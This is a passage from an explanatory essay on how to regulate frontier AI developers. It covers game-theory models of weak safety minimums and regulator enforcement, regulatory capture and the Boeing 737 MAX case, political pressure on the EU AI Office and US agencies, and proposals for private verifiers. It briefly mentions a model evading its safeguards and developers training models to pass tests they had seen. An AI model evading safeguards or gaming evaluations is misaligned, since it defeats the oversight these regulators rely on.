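In a numerical example, revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the generalist stops at 0.25 because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product's safety to 0.50.

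Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it can spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even. It still prefers this to abandoning the product, but it stops at the legal minimum.

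| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the generalist stops contributing at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce the product's safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far, so it keeps contributing as before.

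Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in this version of the model whether or not the companies split the revenue equally, as long as neither takes all of it. In their worked example, the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 minimum. The generalist ends up with 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety is again 0.49.

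A regulator can avoid the problem by setting the specialist's safety minimum at or above the level the product would have reached anyway, or by regulating both companies. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. Token duties on the generalist would not be enough, since Laufer and colleagues still found backfiring in simulations where the rules were weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

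The companies did not choose the more profitable arrangement themselves because they could not rely on promises to each other to invest more. Once the generalist had invested its share, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised. The generalist can foresee this, so it holds back too. A binding rule makes both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation, and it fits Amodei's request for a mandatory delay that would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

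The model leaves out much of the difficulty in regulating frontier AI. Its companies always meet the minimum or leave the market, so the regulator never has to catch anyone. The generalist has no rival building a competing AI model. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, although the effect also appears when they pay for performance too. The result is best read as a warning about where to place a rule, and the exact numbers don't correspond to anything in the real industry.

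That warning applies mainly to laws that regulate the uses of AI but not the makers of general-purpose models. The EU and California have both imposed duties on those makers. Because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, the current gap in Europe is in regulating specialists. In one example from Laufer and colleagues with three specialists, regulating only the generalist made all three products slightly safer but achieved less than regulating everyone.

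### Whether a regulator gains by enforcing

Even a well-designed penalty has no effect if the regulator does not enforce it. Investigations take staff and money, and punishing a powerful company can bring lawsuits and political trouble. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game between users, developers and regulators.

Each round of the game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system. The developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them. As in the race model, players tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better.

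In one example from Alalawi and colleagues, a developer earns 4 units when a user adopts its product and spends 0.5 on safety if it complies with the rules. If it cuts corners, it loses 1.5 when the regulator enforces them. The developer therefore nets 3.5 if it complies, compared with 4 if it cuts corners without enforcement and 2.5 with enforcement. If all users adopt, developers do better by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This is the same deterrence condition as before, because a one-third chance of losing 1.5 is an expected loss of 0.5, the amount saved on safety.

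The regulator also receives 4 units whenever a user adopts the product. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the game, explains this income as a tax on AI sales or a budget that grows as more people use AI. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 units, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

| Regulator's payoff | Developer complies | Developer cuts corners |
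|---|---|---|
| Does not enforce, users adopt anyway | 4 | 4 |
| Enforces, users adopt | 3.5 | 3 |
| Enforces, users adopt, reward of 2 for catching a breach | 3.5 | 5 |
| Does not enforce, so users refuse to adopt | 0 | 0 |

In the basic game, a regulator always does better by not enforcing, since it receives the same income either way. Raising the penalty on developers doesn't change the regulator's incentive. Developers then stop complying, and people keep using AI only if unsafe products still do more good than harm.

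Alalawi and colleagues test two ways to change this. In the first, the government rewards regulators that catch a breach. With a reward of 2 units, regulators gain from enforcing the rules when more than a third of developers are cutting corners. But as enforcement spreads, more developers comply, which leaves fewer breaches to catch and weakens the incentive to enforce. Regulators then relax, developers start cutting corners again, and the cycle repeats.

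Another way to keep a regulator enforcing is for users to adopt AI only where the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce then gets nothing, while one that does gets a payoff of 3.5 even if every developer complies. This removes the incentive to relax enforcement after a period of compliance.

Enforcement lasts in this version only if the regulator's benefit from doing its job exceeds the cost and the penalty exceeds what developers save by cutting corners. Users must also be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one, and enough of them must act on it. When Alalawi and colleagues raise the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5 units, it exceeds the 4 units that adoption brings in, and reputation is no longer enough to sustain enforcement. Users may then reject even products that would have done them some good, because no regulator finds it worthwhile to approve them.

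That condition matters for frontier AI, where testing is expensive and regulators compete with developers for skilled staff and computing power. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments invest in their own ability to assess large models, citing Britain's institute as an example.

### Limits of the three-party game

The regulators in this game resemble private inspection firms more than a public authority. There are many of them, they are self-interested, and their income depends on AI sales. A body like the EU AI Office has a legal mandate, and its officials may enforce the law because they believe in it. But public officials still face costs, and the game shows why good intentions are an unreliable basis for enforcement when all the incentives discourage it.

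Enforcement also carries political risks. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Newsit reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement of the AI Act. If a government can overrule its regulator to avoid a trade dispute, or if the industry captures the regulator, stronger legal powers will not make enforcement more likely.

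Reputation is also a weaker safeguard when the victims are not the users, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In the game, an unsafe product harms the users who adopt it, so they have a reason to care whether the regulator does its job.

The game also assumes that information about regulators is free and accurate. A related model suggests what happens when it isn't. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can pay for media reports on which developers are safe. Safe development did not spread when the reports were too unreliable or too expensive. The model's payoffs also imply that once every developer is safe, a user does better by adopting without paying for a report. If checking on regulators also costs money, users may stop checking after a few years without accidents, just as the regulators in the reward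 scheme stop enforcing.

Buscemi and colleagues replayed the three-party game with language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, making the decisions. The models were generally less trusting and cooperative than the original theory predicts. Making trust depend on the regulator's reputation sometimes made outcomes worse, and the results differed between the two models. This is weak evidence about how real officials behave, but it suggests that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players make decisions.

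Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out companies' ability to relocate and most of the race between developers. In the game's payoffs, a regulator that enforces the rules catches every breach, which no real AI regulator can do. These simplifications probably make enforcement look more effective than it would be.

The game gives a regulator a reason to make its work visible. Alalawi and colleagues propose a public register of models, so that users know which evaluation applies to which system. They also suggest that evaluators publish their planned tests in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected results. Outsiders could then judge whether an evaluator had looked hard for problems, even when it found none.

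## Independence from companies and from governments

A regulator deters developers only if it is willing to act against them. It therefore needs independence, meaning the ability to decide against the wishes of the companies it oversees and of the government of the day. Debates about AI policy mostly concern pressure from companies, but governments want their AI industries to grow, so a regulator that answers to a government may face pressure from it too.

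Independence has four parts. A regulator is legally independent if a statute gives it its own powers and nobody can dismiss its leaders for an unpopular decision. It is financially independent if neither the companies nor the government can cut its budget in retaliation. It has informational independence if it can find things out without relying on what companies choose to tell it, and cultural independence if its staff do not come to see problems the way the industry does.

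A regulator can have some kinds of independence and lack others. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds itself with interest on government securities, and its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, as Caputo (2024) explains in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. Few American agencies have better legal and financial protection. Yet Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, counts it among the agencies that mostly gave the financial industry what it wanted in the years before the 2008 crisis. For example, it declined to enforce consumer protection laws against some lenders owned by bank holding companies.

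The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on Congress's annual budget. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, the president has been able to dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump declined the bureau's next instalment of funding.

OpenAI's board had legal power but lacked information. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned within days. Caputo points out that under OpenAI's 2024 safety procedures, the board still got its information from safety groups whose members the chief executive appointed. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has early access to models but no legal powers.

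### Theories of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator systematically serves the interests of the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The classic account is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products or fix prices.

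Stigler's example of US oil import quotas shows why an industry might prefer a rule to money. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the refiners. But new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share of the cash. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the quotas if they had studied them, but voting on every such issue would take people far too much time.

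He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, where trucks competed best. They were looser where many farmers owned trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

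Stigler also found looser limits in states with better roads. This is weaker evidence for his theory, because a regulator trying to protect the roads for everyone would have done the same. A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can make people safer on balance and still protect large companies from small ones. American drug approval is one example, because established firms can afford the required trials more easily than small innovators.

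Kwak defines capture more strictly, requiring that the industry intended the result and acted to bring it about. He also distinguishes strong capture, which produces regulation that harms the public, from weak capture, which only makes regulation less beneficial. Both are hard to prove. A bank collapse does not show that the regulator served the banks, since a sensible policy can turn out badly. Before 2008, regulators also had plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper.

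### Jobs, outlook and information

Material capture works through money and jobs. An official may go easy on a company that could later hire her, or an agency may depend on fees from the companies it supervises. Kwak's most serious example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator that seemed to court fee-paying banks by promising lax treatment. It let IndyMac backdate a capital injection, which helped the bank avoid restrictions from another agency.

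Cultural capture can happen without a bribe or job offer. According to ProMarket's summary, Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, consider higher in status, or know socially. An official influenced in this way sincerely believes that she is serving the public, which makes the theory hard to test. Kwak acknowledges this difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Regulatory decisions have many causes, and data on officials' social lives are scarce.

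Capture through information happens when a regulator knows only what the industry has told it. Some dependence on industry for information is unavoidable. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* notes that financial firms know more than their regulators, so the two must deal with each other constantly, and an observer can't easily tell whether a given relationship is necessary or corrupting. Companies can exploit their knowledge advantage by withholding information or sending more than officials can check.

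An AI regulator seems most exposed to this form. An honest official with no interest in a job at OpenAI can still reach the wrong decision if OpenAI designed the test, ran it and wrote the summary.

### Rules that are too weak and rules that shut out rivals

Captured rules may be too weak for everyone, or they may cost newcomers more than they cost established companies. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to AI regulation, worries about the newcomers and applies a theory known as "Bootleggers and Baptists". The theory is named after two groups that wanted bans on selling alcohol, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers to reduce competition. On this view, sincere campaigners for AI safety give large developers a respectable reason to seek rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

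R Street points out that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Such competition gives established developers a reason to want protection from rivals. But these figures don't show that any AI rule has protected them, and the fierce competition suggests that no rule has done so to any great extent so far. California's SB 53 also exempts small companies from its heavier duties.

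In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape any law written specifically for AI, and he prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm. That would avoid creating a new agency for the industry to capture, but it would leave the gaps in liability described earlier.

A law can also have both faults if it only requires what the leading developers already do. It costs them nothing and makes them no safer, while their competitors have to spend money to catch up. A former congressional staffer described this motive for supporting regulation to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), whose *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is the most detailed study so far of industry influence on American AI policy.

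### What experts say about influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Thirteen of the interviews were with Americans or people in US institutions, broadly speaking, and four were with people in European and British organisations. Nobody they contacted worked at a company that was developing general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Six came up most often:

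| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Describing AI as a race with China; offering voluntary commitments as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research; supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising favourable uses |
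| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles; events held jointly with news outlets |

Most of the experts feared weak or absent regulation more than rules that shut out rivals. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since computing costs already keep most companies out. Another thought companies were not yet trying to block rivals because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies, now that OpenAI and Anthropic each earn at least $10 billion a quarter.

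The former staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than Congress does. The staffer also said that hiring technical staff makes congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that technical staff correct mistakes, or that they bring the industry's outlook with them, particularly when companies help pay for the posts.

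The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changes policy. A regulator's gradual change of outlook is harder to notice than a dinner with lobbyists. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees non-randomly and prompted them with a list. The interviews took place before any jurisdiction they covered was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they reveal little about how companies treat a regulator that enforces such rules.

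Interviews also cannot settle whether capture has occurred. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and because they did not agree on what the public interest requires, they could not agree on when a policy works against it. Most did not think that US policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their study as evidence that it was.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

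The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a well-documented case of a regulator that depended on a company it oversaw. The FAA must certify every new airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. Since 2009, large manufacturers have done this work through internal units. The FAA supervises each unit, but the company selects, pays and manages the staff. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

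Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training.

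This gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS look minor. In 2013 its employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and training. One of the employees authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan, according to the 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS considerably stronger and extended it to low speeds. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

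Some FAA test pilots knew of the 2016 change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

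In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union did so a day later, and the FAA the day after that.

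The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the plane and to ground it after the first crash. It mainly lacked information, and the employees who were supposed to supply that information faced pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in the House report, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Delegation may not be entirely to blame. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and generally effective. Aviation had also become far safer over the decades in which the FAA used it. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020, but it required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the work, banned companies from interfering with them, and limited delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has reviewed them itself.

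An AI regulator that relied on developers' own evaluations would be in a weaker position than the FAA. The FAA could check Boeing's work against detailed engineering standards and decades of crash investigations, and nothing comparable exists for frontier models.

### When the government wants speed

Governments have often asked one agency both to promote an industry and to restrain it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. An official with both duties can treat a delay as a failure even when the delay is needed for safety.

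Something similar has happened in AI and technology policy. In January 2025 the British government, seeking faster growth, replaced the chair of its competition regulator with a former head of Amazon's UK business. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Besides its testing work, the centre must now also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

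In his first week back in office, President Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In July 2025 he said that foolish rules must not stop the industry, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal regulator under his direction would find it hard to restrain a leading American developer, however strong the regulator's evidence.

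A respectable argument for political control of regulators is that slowing AI development involves trade-offs between safety, prosperity and military strength, and voters can remove a president who gets them wrong but not a commissioner. Political control can also make enforcement stricter, as it did when China halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. But it weakens deterrence, because enforcement then changes with the government's priorities, and a developer with friends in government can reasonably expect leniency.

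### The AI Office inside the European Commission

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department. It has no separate legal personality, and the power to fine belongs to the Commission as a whole. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not make the AI Office similarly independent of the commissioners above it. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the office some protection from national governments such as France's or Germany's, but not from the Commission's own priorities.

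Those priorities include building a European AI industry. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner whose department enforces the Act, is also responsible for this kind of investment. A strict reading of the Act could burden the European companies she is trying to help, while leniency towards them would support American complaints of bias.

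The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. A few days later the Commission was due to fine Google for abusing its power in online advertising, but Reuters reported that an objection from the trade commissioner had delayed the fine. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, and Trump threatened a new trade investigation the same day.

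The Google case shows that trade officials can delay a decision, but the Commission still went ahead despite a direct threat. In that case, the Commission could rely on years of precedent in competition law. The AI Office would be bringing its first case, on a disputed reading of a new law, and might find it harder to resist such pressure.

Even occasional interference would weaken deterrence. If political objections stopped half the cases in the earlier illustration, the chance of punishment would fall from 41% to about 20%. That is slightly too low to deter the $70 billion developer, even if it faced a suspension as well as the fine.

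The Act gives the office one outside source of pressure, a scientific panel whose experts must be independent of AI developers. The Commission doesn't have to act on the panel's alerts, but failing to act would be harder to defend after an alert than without one.

### US agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect some regulators by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five seats with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

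In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC makes rules, investigates companies and sues them. The Court held that these are executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, and that he must therefore be free to remove anyone who exercises them. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such removal and had been the legal basis for other independent agencies.

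The ruling also effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The dissenting justices listed other agencies whose protection is now in doubt, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In a companion case, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay for now because the administration had not given her a chance to defend herself (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

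Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials whom the president cannot control do not become neutral experts, and often just become more obedient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong". The decision means Congress can no longer create a federal AI commission that writes and enforces rules under leaders whom the president cannot fire. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would instead give their emergency powers to cabinet departments, whose heads presidents have always been able to dismiss.

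Congress may still be able to protect a body that only investigates and reports. The Court said that some offices may carry no executive power, but it declined to define the boundary. An evaluator that tested models and published the results but could not issue orders would have a better claim to protection than a regulator. The United States may therefore have to choose between an AI body with independent leaders and one with binding powers, or set up one of each.

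Technical staff may be at risk too. The ABA Journal reports that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called the ruling's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it makes no exception for civil service protections. Other precedents still protect ordinary federal employees. If courts overturned them, an administration could dismiss an evaluator for an inconvenient test result. The ruling does not affect state regulators, since it concerns only the president's powers.

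### Remedies and what they cost

Some remedies reduce the risk of capture by companies, and a few also help against political interference. All of them require giving up some expertise, speed or secrecy.

Regulators can rotate staff to a different company every few years, before they grow too close to the people they supervise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant. But rotation also loses knowledge, because an inspector who has learned how one company works has to start again at another. In AI this knowledge is scarce and companies change their methods quickly, so short rotations could leave a regulator permanently inexperienced. Keeping one long-serving specialist on each team while the others rotate would preserve some of that knowledge.

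A cooling-off period bars officials from working for a company they supervised for a set time after they leave office. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year. It is unclear how much harm the prospect of an industry job does. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. A long ban would discourage people from joining the regulator, especially when developers pay so much more. A ban of about a year that covers only the companies an official supervised seems a reasonable compromise.

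In a cross-company review, one team asks every developer the same questions at once, such as how each contains its agents during tests. A team that can compare the answers is less likely to accept one company's habits as normal, and it can see which developers are lagging. However, the team will also handle several competitors' secrets, so a leak would do more damage, and comparing developers won't expose a mistake they all make.

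Overlapping agencies provide a second opinion. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and the EU's aviation agency later did its own review before letting the plane fly again. Overlap duplicates work and sometimes produces contradictory orders. It can also backfire if companies can choose their regulator, as American banks could when the Office of Thrift Supervision competed for their fees. Overlap works best when each agency can act without the others' consent.

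For AI, overlapping jurisdictions are also the main remaining protection against political control in the United States, because even a president who can direct every federal regulator cannot direct those in California or the EU. This makes the debate over preemption more important, since a federal law that displaced state rules would leave American oversight of frontier developers largely to officials whom the president can dismiss.

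Interference by companies or governments is easier to detect when a regulator publishes its decisions and the reasons for them. The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes became public only when the House committee released it in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. If the FAA had published it a year earlier, airlines and foreign regulators could have judged for themselves whether to keep flying. An AI regulator could publish its technical staff's findings separately from the final decision, so that outsiders would see when its leaders overruled the staff.

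Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. Publication also carries particular risks in AI. A detailed account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help someone reproduce the evasion, and companies may say less to a regulator that publishes what it hears. Withholding sensitive details until the developer has fixed the problem would reduce the first risk. The second is smaller where the regulator can demand the information.

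## Who chooses and pays the inspectors

Few governments have the specialists and computing power to test every frontier model themselves. Several proposals would therefore give much of the work to private inspectors and charge developers for it. An inspector who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, so it matters how inspectors are hired and paid.

The proposals differ in who writes the safety standard, who picks the inspector, who pays, and who can punish a developer that fails inspection. A public agency can do all of this itself. The alternatives divide the work among developers, private organisations and the state.

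### An agency or an industry-funded body

By July 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies wanted a national body to check the most powerful models, but they disagreed about its form. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

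In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. He expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. He hoped to have it working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

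The voluntary stage looks like the weakest part of this plan because a developer that waits for a review could fall behind one that doesn't. The body would also consult developers when designing its first tests and build secret tests only later. Until then, companies could train their models to do well on tests they had seen.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body, with a board made up of independent directors and a representative from each member company. Companies would also lend it safety staff to help write the audit rules. Industry funding would let it pay market wages, which government pay scales rule out. The paper acknowledges that companies might capture such a body, but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would give outsiders a role too. The point about lobbying is fair,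 but board seats would also give companies a vote on the rules, which lobbyists don't have.

FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving several detailed complaints, so FINRA's record is weak evidence about which form is better.

### Licensed verifiers

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every company must choose and pay one of these regulators, but it can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and each can invent its own methods.

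*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an optional system. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, a certified developer would get a "safe harbour", or protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it broke the private body's rules or behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The developer would remain liable for its own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still sue over an attack like the one in July.

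The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still only a bill, would require each of the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find them adequate.

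The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get bad news softened before the under secretary sees it. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the secretary could then order the developer to stop.

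A developer that refused the verifier access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in that much in less than eight minutes. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill sets no specific fine for failing to carry out a verifier's recommendations, though the under secretary could issue regulations that require corrective action.

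Connecticut is trying the idea in a small pilot programme. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). Certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The pilot covers compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, so it may reveal more about how verifiers treat their customers than about whether they can assess catastrophic risk.

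The Institute for Law & AI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer would assess the developer before agreeing to cover it, and would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger.

The White House accord of September 2026 asks less of developers than any of these plans. Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive both sets of findings. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. One improvement is that the board committee would hear directly from the outside auditor, not just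 from the chief executive's appointees.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The agency, under a statute | The agency | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | The agency |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first with developers' help | The body | Mostly developers | Nobody at first; later, a failed model could not enter the US market |
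| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets the goal; verifiers propose methods for approval | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce and the courts |
| Ball's private governance | Each private body | The developer | Usually the developer | The private body, by withdrawing certification |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, through its conditions of cover | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, through price or refusal; the state, if a developer has no cover |
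| White House accord | The companies | The company | Presumably the company | Nobody |

### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball accepts that AI companies might capture a regulator, but he worries more about capture by other powerful groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single agency with broad authority over AI would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. Ball thinks these groups have every right to argue their case, but that choosing between their interests and those of consumers is a political decision that elected legislators should make openly.

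He also objects to the government's monopoly on regulation. He argues that Americans distrust monopolies in most other fields, yet nearly everyone assumes that only the state can regulate. Competing private bodies could try different methods, including AI tools that monitor other AI systems. Government agencies are usually slow to adopt such tools.

Even a well-designed agency might not get enough money. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties often supported the controls, but the bureau still lacked funds and used outdated computer systems. By most accounts, the British and American AI institutes had recruited able people, so he does not claim that governments can't hire experts.

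Finally, developers need to share safety information with each other, but doing so directly could break antitrust law. They could share it through an intermediary, though they might not trust a government agency that could later use it against them. Ball thinks a neutral private body would earn their trust more easily.

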